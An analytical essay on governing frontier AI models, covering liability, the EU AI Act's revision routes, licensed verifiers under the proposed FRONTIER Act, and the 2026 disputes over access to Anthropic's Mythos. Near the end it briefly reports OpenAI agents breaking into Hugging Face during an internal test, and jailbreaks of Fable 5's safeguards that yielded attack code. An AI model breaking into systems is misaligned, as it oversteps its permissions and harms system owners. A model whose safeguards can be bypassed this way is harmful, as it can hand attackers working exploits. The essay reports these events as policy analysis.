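David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are apparent, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. European legislators faced both problems. In 2021 the European Commission could have regulated model suppliers before they had much at stake, but it did not expect general-purpose models to matter so much. By late 2023 the need was clearer, but by then national governments had developers to protect.

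A capability jump leaves less time to act between when a model's dangers become apparent and when they become hard to control. With open-weight models, there may be no time at all if the danger becomes apparent only after the developer has published the parameters. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. Offering a model through an API before publishing its parameters is such a decision, because the provider can still withdraw it.

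Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, gave two reasons in 2011 for the growing gap between technology and law. Laws tend to be written as if technology will stand still, and the institutions that could update them have become slower. The EU's rules on electronic money are an example. New services such as PayPal soon made a 2000 directive obsolete, and the EU had to adopt another in 2009 (Pagallo 2025, *LLMs meet the AI Act*).

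Legislators often try to keep rules from becoming outdated by using technology-neutral wording, which applies equally to any technology. The AI Act's phrase "high-impact capabilities" is fairly neutral, because it covers a capable model however it was made. The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is not neutral, because it is a good measure only if capability comes mainly from training compute. Pagallo warns that the Act could need revising too often. More neutral wording would reduce that need, but it is much harder for a company to tell whether its model has high-impact capabilities than whether its training run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

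Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar at Harvard, analyzed this trade-off in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit of 90 km/h is a rule, because lawmakers decide what is allowed before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and enforce, because drivers and courts have to work out what they mean each time. Rules therefore make the most sense where many people repeatedly face the same situation.

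Many firms fine-tune models in similar ways, so a rule such as the Commission's one-third indicator can save each of them a separate legal analysis. Perhaps a dozen developers work at the frontier, and each new model differs from the last. Kaplow's reasoning favors a standard for frontier models, such as the duty to use state-of-the-art evaluations. Frequent jumps in capability strengthen this argument, because a detailed rule may become useless before it has been applied often enough to justify the effort of writing it.

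A standard, such as the Act's requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity, allows for new safeguards but doesn't specify them. Someone has to judge which safeguards are adequate, and after a jump in capabilities neither the AI Office nor the developer may know. Even so, a standard can be enforced before harm occurs. The Commission can enforce the cybersecurity requirement before anyone has stolen a model.

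### How much of the time a rule fits

Some rough arithmetic shows how the frequency of jumps interacts with the speed of revision. Suppose that jumps large enough to defeat a particular rule arrive at random, on average q times a year, and that legislators repair the rule every R years. The chance that it still fits t years after a repair is e^(−qt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of the time that the rule fits:

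share = (1 − e^(−qR)) ÷ (qR)

| Time between repairs | One jump every five years (q = 0.2) | One jump a year (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 95% | 79% |
| 2 years | 82% | 43% |
| 5 years | 63% | 20% |

If capabilities jump every five years, repairing a rule every two years keeps it fit about 80 percent of the time. If they jump every year, the same schedule leaves the rule unfit more than half the time, and legislators would have to repair it every six months to get back to about 80 percent.

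These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured q. The formula assumes that jumps are independent and arrive at a constant average rate, that a single jump defeats the rule completely, and that each repair takes effect at once and fully restores the rule. Repairs may fix only part of the problem, which would worsen the results. Jumps may also come in clusters, as with Mythos and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. For the same average number of jumps, clustering would improve the results, because some jumps would hit a rule that had already failed. The formula also leaves out how steady progress gradually weakens a rule.

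The rate q depends on the rule as well as the technology. The cyber advances of 2026 would have made obsolete a law that fixed a particular test, but not a duty to assess offensive cyber capability. If legislators replace a specific rule that fails about once a year with a broader one that fails about once every five years, and still revise it every two years, the rule fits 82 percent of the time instead of 43 percent. Revising the specific rule every six months would help about as much. The calculation leaves out the uncertainty that broader wording creates for companies.

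### Whether to rely on liability instead

If rules written in advance fit only part of the time, legislators could rely more on ex-post liability, where a court judges a case after the harm and doesn't have to predict the next jump in capabilities. A developer that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to use everything it now knows to prevent it, including things the legislators didn't know when they wrote the rules.

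In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell set out four conditions for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than the regulator about the risks and the cost of reducing them. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it would probably escape a lawsuit. The fourth condition, administrative cost, usually favors liability, because courts get involved only after harm occurs, while regulators supervise every company.

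Developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, which favors liability over rules written in advance. Their knowledge advantage is smaller when they haven't discovered a danger either, and a public body such as AISI can sometimes test for risks that individual companies understand poorly.

A company's ability to pay matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth €5 billion has a model with a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing €100 billion in damage. The expected harm is €100 million a year. But the company can lose no more than €5 billion, so its expected loss is only €5 million a year, and liability gives it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. A safety duty can require it to spend more. Insurance could help cover the damage, but insurers would also have trouble pricing a danger that has never occurred.

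Developers also have a good chance of escaping lawsuits. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, especially if it was an open-weight model run on a private computer. In the recruitment example, the model company and the software firm could probably afford to compensate a rejected applicant, but the applicant is unlikely to find out that the tool treated older people unfairly, or whether the model was the cause.

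Administrative cost is a weaker reason to prefer liability at the frontier than in most industries, because there are few developers to supervise. It is still a reason not to extend the full safety duties to thousands of downstream firms. Together, Shavell's conditions support safety duties that apply before any harm occurs for the few models that could cause enormous harm, and relying more on liability for ordinary models, provided that victims can get the evidence they need.

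In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims get that evidence. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose it for high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output, unless the company could disprove it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

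The directive would have made it easier to sue, but it would still have depended on rules written in advance. A victim could have used the presumption against the provider of a high-risk system only by showing that the provider had breached certain requirements of the AI Act. If a jump in capabilities had made those requirements inadequate, a provider could have met them all, caused harm and still avoided the presumption. Liability adapts to new dangers only if courts can find a company careless even when it has followed the rules.

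Victims can still sue under national law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require the victim to prove fault. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination as such. It could therefore help someone injured by a defective AI product, but not the rejected applicant.

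### Acting early with poor rules

Supporters of early regulation can accept much of this and still argue that some harms are too severe to regulate only after they happen. They can argue that if an AI-assisted attack could kill thousands of people, compensating victims afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing it, and a rule that works half the time is better than none.

We can test this argument with the liability example, where the expected harm is €100 million a year. Suppose a rule reduces the risk by 20 percent while it fits and does nothing while it doesn't. It prevents about €8.6 million of expected harm a year if it fits 43 percent of the time, and about €16 million if it fits 82 percent of the time. If the possible catastrophe were ten times as large, both figures would be too. Even a rule that often fails can therefore be worth a considerable cost if the harm is severe enough.

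The conclusion changes if the rule gives false assurance. Suppose that while the rule doesn't fit, people relax other precautions and the risk rises by a share a. If the rule fits for a share f of the time and reduces the risk by a share r while it does, it makes people safer overall only if f × r is greater than (1 − f) × a. If the rule fits 43 percent of the time and reduces the risk by 20 percent while it does, it does more harm than good once false assurance raises the risk by more than about 15 percent. If it fits 82 percent of the time, false assurance would have to raise the risk by more than about 94 percent for the rule to do more harm than good.

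This inequality does not depend on the size of the catastrophe, because a harm ten times as severe multiplies both the value of a useful rule and the damage from a counterproductive one by ten. Severity can therefore justify an expensive rule, or one that often does nothing, but not one that makes companies and officials less careful.

Irreversibility is a better reason to act early, but it supports some duties more than others. Protecting a model's parameters from theft, reporting incidents and delaying an open-weight release all keep choices open. They don't depend much on predicting which ability will appear next, unlike a requirement to pass a named test, which depends on it heavily.

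Farrell, who works at the think tank Pour Demain, wants to go further and require official authorisation before a provider can release a systemic-risk model, as EU law does for medicines. This would preserve officials' options while they investigate. But an approval would be based on tests of one version, and the later version of Mythos was considerably stronger than the one AISI tested first. Authorities would have to limit each approval to the version they had tested and review it when testing methods improved. Delay also has a downside. Anthropic's partners used Mythos to fix flaws in their software before its wider release, and a long wait for authorisation could have given attackers more time to find those flaws first.

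## Keeping the rules current: revision, later detail and outside verifiers

When a jump in model capabilities makes a rule obsolete, someone has to write a better one and get others to agree. The AI Act's model-level rules can change in four main ways, listed in the table from slowest to fastest. The faster ways generally allow smaller changes.

| Route | Who decides | What it can change | How long it takes |
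|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the Act | Parliament and the Council, after a Commission proposal | Anything in the Act | Eight months for the 2026 amendments, over three years for the original Act |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Compute thresholds, designation criteria and lists of required documentation | Drafting time plus up to three months, or six if Parliament or the Council asks for longer |
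| New version of the Code of Practice | Independent experts and companies, with the AI Office organizing the work | Recommended ways to meet the duties | Just over nine months for the first version |
| New guidelines | The Commission | The Commission's own interpretation of the Act | About three months from consultation to publication in 2025 |

### Amending the Act: the AI Omnibus

Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. But the Commission proposed the first amendments in November 2025, in the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

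The negotiators nearly missed that date. In spring 2026 talks broke down over whether machinery and medical devices should follow their own product laws instead of the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* recounts. After a compromise, the European Parliament (2026) approved the text on 16 June. The Council then approved it by the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

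Eight months is quick for EU legislation, but a date that most of the negotiators wanted to avoid was approaching. They face no similar pressure when a compute threshold gradually stops identifying the right models.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but did not change the dates of the model-level rules. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise those systems. The model-level rules depended on neither, because providers already had the Code of Practice and the Commission supervises them itself.

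The contrast shows that a law is easier to start on time when one body can supply the missing detail. It does not show that the model-level duties are better designed or that providers comply with them. Legislators also did not use the Omnibus to reconsider those duties in light of Mythos, although the European Parliament invited Anthropic to a hearing on the model during the talks.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels only gave itself more time. This seems fair for the high-risk rules. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for the missing standards from Europe's standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

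But the Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, where the provider intends this or fails to take reasonable precautions against it. The recitals cite the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act's adoption. Legislators can therefore respond to a new harm within months if it is visible and few people defend it. A model's growing skill in virology is harder to see, and its provider has a reason to dispute it.

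### Changing the detail without changing the Act

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold and add benchmarks under Article 51(3), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *CHAPTER V*. It does this through delegated acts, which are laws it writes itself to adjust non-essential parts of a statute. It can also revise the designation criteria in Annex XIII and the lists of what providers must document.

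The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current procedure. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power, which otherwise lasts until August 2029 and then renews automatically every five years.

The Commission could therefore cut the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by delegated act, but it could not use a delegated act to designate a protein-design model that isn't general-purpose, because that would extend the Act to a new kind of model. The threshold is still the one legislators agreed in 2023.

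The Code of Practice goes into more detail than a delegated act normally would, but it took longer to write. The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with about 1,000 participants. Independent experts led the work and published three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025. *Article 56* had set a deadline of 2 May, so the Code was ten weeks late. It appeared about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply.

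A revision could be quicker, since the drafters would have a text to start from. But Article 56 sets no timetable for one. It asks the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews "as appropriate" (wording as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Omnibus slightly simplified the last stage by removing the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal implementing act. The Commission now only assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result.

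The Code is voluntary, which also limits how strict a revision can be. If a new version were much stricter, some signatories might leave, and the AI Office would have to examine each of those companies' own methods, as it does with Meta's. Harmonised standards would give companies a stronger reason to follow detailed rules, because those that met the standards would be presumed to comply with the law. As of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and judging by the high-risk standards, they would take years.

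Guidelines are the fastest route because the Commission can issue them without anyone else's vote. In 2025 it raised its proposed threshold for general-purpose models tenfold between the consultation in April and publication in July. But guidelines do not bind providers and cannot change the 10²⁵ threshold.

### What American officials could change

The FRONTIER Act would make an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for most revisions. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, this official would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and would then have to review them at least once a year. After Mythos, for example, the Under Secretary could have required every framework to cover attacks on company networks. Changes would not need a vote in Congress, but the Under Secretary would have to publish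 a proposal and consider public comments, as U.S. agencies usually do.

The power to change which companies the bill covers is much narrower. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending at least every two years, but could only raise them. This limit is hard to reconcile with the bill's instructions to choose thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, and to take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

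Improving algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, in line with past estimates, it falls ninefold in two years. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 could then match one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ in 2026. The newer model would be well below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the older one exceeds, although both could do the same damage. The Under Secretary could say so publicly but could not bring the newer model's developer under the law.

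Cheaper hardware can be a reason to raise the compute threshold, because it lets more companies train large models that are unremarkable by the standards of the day. But small dangerous models can appear in the same year, and raising the threshold would exempt more of them too. Since a single compute figure can't solve both problems, legislators could let officials raise the general threshold while designating individual models below it, as the Commission can.

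Letting an agency raise the threshold but not lower it protects small companies from an agency that wants to expand its reach. But then only Congress can lower the threshold, and Congress has been slow to pass AI legislation. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026.

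The bill also requires 180 days' notice before a new threshold takes effect. Notice is most useful to companies about to take on duties, which need time to hire staff and run tests. Under this bill a new threshold can only remove duties, so the notice goes to the companies that need it least.

### The case for leaving rules alone

Companies object to frequent revision because they have to plan ahead. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued more generally in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that it is a failure of law to change rules so often that people cannot guide their conduct by them. An AI developer may reserve computing capacity to train a model a year before releasing it. If the threshold falls during training, the developer could have to meet the full safety duties for a model it designed and budgeted for without them.

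The Omnibus illustrates another drawback of revising rules. A software firm that spent the spring of 2026 preparing its recruitment tool for the high-risk rules learned in the last week of July that it had sixteen more months, while a competitor that had done nothing saved the expense of preparing. If legislators postpone rules often enough, companies will learn to wait, and the next deadline will have less effect.

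This is a good reason to give notice and to spare models already in training, but both measures take time that regulators may not have. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows about 2.4-fold during a 180-day notice period. A threshold that falls according to a published schedule would reduce this conflict. Companies could see in 2026 the threshold planned for 2028, and officials would need to intervene only if the schedule turned out to be wrong.

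The objection is also stronger for small firms than for frontier developers. Thousands of firms fine-tune models, and many could not afford to have a lawyer reread the rules every six months. Frontier developers employ specialists who follow each change, and they already update their own safety frameworks regularly. Frequent revision is therefore more reasonable for the safety duties of a dozen large companies than for the rules that decide when a small firm becomes a provider.

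### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid some of this rewriting by leaving test methods out of the law. For the largest developers, private organisations would propose the methods and the government would judge whether they are good enough. The bill calls these bodies independent verification organisations. The process would work as follows:

1. A would-be verifier sends the Under Secretary a plan. It describes the tests and other methods the verifier would use, how it would have developers correct any deficiencies, and how it would keep its methods up to date.
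2. The Under Secretary grants a licence after finding that the verifier is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate to secure the required outcome. That outcome is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.
3. The developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether the response is adequate.
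4. If a new ability or other evidence invalidates an earlier finding, the verifier must report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion.
5. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if changes in technology make the verifier's methods obsolete. The same applies if the verifier loses its independence, or if models it has verified fail to achieve the outcome, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

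Suppose a verifier's plan relies on a set of virology problems, and within a year every new model solves all of them. If a statute had named the test, Congress would have to amend the statute. Under the bill, the verifier has to find a harder test or lose its business. It also has a reason to start looking early, because a competitor with a better test could take its clients.

The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. They proposed that governments decide what outcomes they want and require AI companies to buy regulation from private firms. The government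 would license those firms according to whether they achieve the outcomes, and the firms would compete to achieve them at the lowest cost.

The American bill is more cautious. Its verifiers assess a developer's framework instead of writing the rules, and the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements. Fathom (2026), which supports independent verification, nevertheless welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework of its kind so far.

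### Whether verifiers would stay strict

Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, the same arrangement that worries Bullock about auditors in Illinois. Perhaps five companies would be large enough to need a verifier, so one with two clients could lose half its income by offending either of them. To limit this risk, the bill would have the Under Secretary write conflict-of-interest rules and allow the Under Secretary to order another assessment to check a verifier's findings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent. But if there were only three verifiers, revoking one licence could leave a developer with nobody qualified to assess it, so officials might hesitate to revoke one.

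The bill also shields verifiers from most lawsuits. If a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct. Few firms might enter the market without this immunity, since none could pay for a catastrophe, but it leaves a merely careless verifier with little to fear except losing its licence.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other auditors repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more honestly, and their factories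 polluted less. Congress could have the Under Secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers.

Qualified people are scarce too. The best candidates often work for AI companies, and the independence rules might require them to wait before joining a verifier. Governments also have trouble recruiting them. Farrell reports that AISI pays technical experts double the usual civil service salary, while the EU's AI Office offers its technology specialists contracts that come up for renewal every year and last at most six years. The AI Office began looking for a Lead Scientific Adviser in late 2024 and had filled the post by the time the European Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), about a year and a half later.

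One advantage of the scheme is that private verifiers can pay experts more than the government can. But the Under Secretary still needs experts who can tell a good plan from a bad one. A shortage of experts would also delay the rules. Developers don't need a verifier until a year after the government first licenses one that can take on a client, so if no applicant qualifies, the requirement never takes effect.

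The required outcome is the hardest problem, because nobody can yet measure it. Hadfield and Clark's scheme suits harms that are common enough to count, such as road crashes, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose the models that one verifier approves carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. That verifier has about a 90 percent chance of a clean record after ten years. A verifier whose models carry a tenth of that risk has about a 99 percent chance. Both records would usually be clean, so the government could not use them to decide which licence to revoke.

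The Under Secretary would therefore have to judge the verifiers' methods directly, the task the scheme was supposed to hand to the market. Measuring things that happen more often would partly solve this. The government could pay a separate team to attack models that a verifier had passed and count how often the team got around the safeguards. It could also compare a verifier's forecasts of a model's abilities with later results. Such checks would need good records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

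Licensed verifiers therefore look more promising for keeping tests up to date than for deciding how much risk is acceptable. A verifier can find that a virology test has become too easy. But whether a model's benefits justify a small chance of mass death is a public decision, and the bill's formula leaves much of it to a company that the developer pays.

### General principles that become specific

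In *From Principles to Rules*, Jonas Schuett and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators start with broad principles, such as requiring developers to keep their models secure, and closely supervise how each company applies them. Meanwhile, regulators would urgently build up their own expertise. As they learned which practices worked, they would turn more of the principles into specific rules.

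The paper makes this recommendation because regulators understand the risks poorly, many safety practices are new, and developers are in the best position to improve them. The balance between principles and rules should change if those conditions do. The proposal also allows some duties to become specific sooner than others. Officials could soon write fairly exact rules on encrypting a model's parameters, because security engineers have long experience with encryption. But officials might have to leave tests for loss of control to a general principle for years.

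European law already has part of this structure, with broad duties in Article 55 and more detail in the Code. But the approach depends most on expert supervision at the beginning, when a new regulator has the fewest experts. If supervision is weak, companies decide for themselves what the principles mean, and their habits may later become the official rules. Repeated jumps in capability could also prevent practices from settling. To guard against this, legislators could have the general principle behind a specific rule replace it when a defined event occurs, such as a new model getting full marks on the official test. Companies would still have the duty but could no longer meet it by passing that test.

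This seems the best general answer for frontier models, because the duty still applies when the detailed rules fail. It suits small firms less well, as Kaplow's analysis would imply.

### Authorisation before release

If models needed official permission before release, regulators would rely less on rules written in advance, because officials would judge each model on the evidence available at the time. Farrell proposes this for systemic-risk models in a future revision of the AI Act. He points out that the Act requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells a high-risk hiring tool, but has no equivalent requirement for a model like Mythos. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the provider of a hiring tool normally carries out that assessment itself.

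The number of decisions could be manageable. If twelve developers each released four models or major updates a year, officials would have 48 cases. If each case took 20 working days, the Code's benchmark for most evaluations, about four teams could handle them. The teams would be hard to recruit, but the EU has the means to do it.

Deciding when officials should refuse a permit is harder. Medicine regulators can rely on trials that count how many patients recover and how many suffer side effects. An AI authority would have to weigh benefits against catastrophic risk using the same poor data that a licensed verifier would have. Officials would also face more blame for approving a model that caused a disaster than for holding back one that would have helped people, so they might refuse too often. Requiring a permit for release also would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging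 Face during an internal test.

These objections are weaker when a developer wants to publish the parameters of a systemic-risk model, because officials can reverse a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken approval. Legislators could start by requiring authorisation only for these releases. Officials would then have fewer cases to decide, and most developers could still update their models without waiting for permission.

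## Supervision and enforcement: information, access to models and emergency powers

Neither the EU nor the United States legally requires developers to get official permission before releasing a model. The EU's AI Office supervises providers and, since 2 August 2026, has been able to compel them to cooperate. The US government has relied mostly on voluntary cooperation, but a June 2026 order led Anthropic to shut down two of the world's most capable models within hours.

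### From a question to a fine

If the AI Office suspected that the model company in the recruitment example had understated how well its model can break into computer networks, it would normally talk to the company first. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Office calls such "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool.

If talking doesn't settle the matter, the Commission can formally request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else it needs to judge whether the company is complying. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

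If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate risks at EU level, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can use outside experts and request access through an API or to the source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets officials request the model's parameters and every level of access that the provider's employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging that would record their tests, so that it can't use the records to train its next model to pass.

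According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can then ask a provider to meet its documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, compares this to EU competition law in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Companies in competition cases can settle in this way without a formal finding that they broke the law.

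The Commission can also impose the fines described earlier, of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, on a provider that withholds information, blocks an evaluation or ignores a requested measure. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can see most of the Commission's file, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

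The July regulation also lets the Commission act in an emergency before it opens proceedings. It can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must first make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention emergency orders, so a provider that received one could argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power that legislators never granted.

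CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, asked for stronger rights of defence in the procedure and better protection of models' security in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). The security concern is reasonable, because every extra copy of a model's parameters is another that could be stolen. The final text requires outside experts to follow security protocols, and officials could reduce the risk further by testing models on the provider's own servers.

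### A small office with a growing job

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit in late July. The Scientific Panel's 60 members and the lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, support the office's staff.

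Christoph considers the Office significantly under-resourced. He cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit. The July amendments added to the Office's work by making it responsible for AI systems built by the same provider as their underlying model, and for AI within the largest online platforms. For a company like OpenAI, the Office therefore supervises both the model and the chatbot built on it.

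### Who got access to Mythos

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 tested this arrangement before the AI Office had its new powers. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because of the cyber abilities described earlier. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. AISI, the British government's testing institute, also got access.

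LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's model despite talks with the company. Around the same time, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission access to its own new cyber-capable model.

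Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June, nearly two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, that ENISA would be the first EU body with access.

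AISI got earlier access through cooperation with Anthropic, not under a law like the AI Act. Anthropic probably cooperated partly because AISI had a team of experienced testers whose findings were useful to the company. The Commission had the stronger law, but the relevant part did not yet apply.

### What European law allowed

Until August 2026, as Christoph explains, the AI Office could only engage with providers informally. Officials could learn what Anthropic had found in its tests from the documents it produced under the Code of Practice, but they could not require the company to let them run their own tests.

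It is also unclear whether the Act applied to Mythos in April. Supplying the model commercially to even one European company could count as placing it on the market, but supplying it only to American partners would not. Sioli hoped Anthropic would have met its commitments under the Code "if and when" it released Mythos to the public, which suggests she saw public release as the important moment.

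The Commission has sometimes taken a broader view. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) does not apply the exclusion for purely internal use to systemic-risk models. On that reading, a company could have duties for such a model before selling it, if there was some link to the EU.

Even if the August powers had been in force in April, officials might have had trouble getting access to Mythos. Articles 91 to 93 apply to a model's provider. Anthropic was the provider of its older Claude models, but it could have argued that this gave the Commission no right to inspect a new model that it wasn't selling in Europe. An order to withdraw Mythos from the European market would have achieved nothing if the model wasn't there. A Commission spokesperson promised in May to obtain access "if needed" once the powers began, but that would be easier after a European release.

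### The American shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Claude Fable 5 had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic supplied Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners for defensive work.

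On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut down both models for everyone.

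The government did not publish its legal basis. The American legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein thinks it most likely used the Export Administration Regulations (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). These rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. They also let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without the public consultation that new rules normally need. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

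Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible but doubts that it extends that far. Export law fits a model's parameters best, because they are the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a question. The law might also cover particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. It has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend it to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law didn't cover it.

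Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. It controls which countries' citizens receive a technology, so the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to tell its users apart by citizenship. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to repair their software.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Amazon researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, bypassing some of its safeguards, and got it to identify software flaws. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers had obtained working attack code for only one flaw, and that every other model the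 company tested could produce the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

If those tests are right, almost all the danger the shutdown removed could still be found elsewhere. But the tests are the company's own, and AISI had developed a partial jailbreak of its safeguards within a few hours, according to The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Officials who saw a first breach might reasonably have feared a worse one. It is harder to justify their giving Anthropic no details in the letter and reportedly having no plan to treat comparable models the same way. Anthropic was also in court at the time over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it, which made a political motive harder to rule out.

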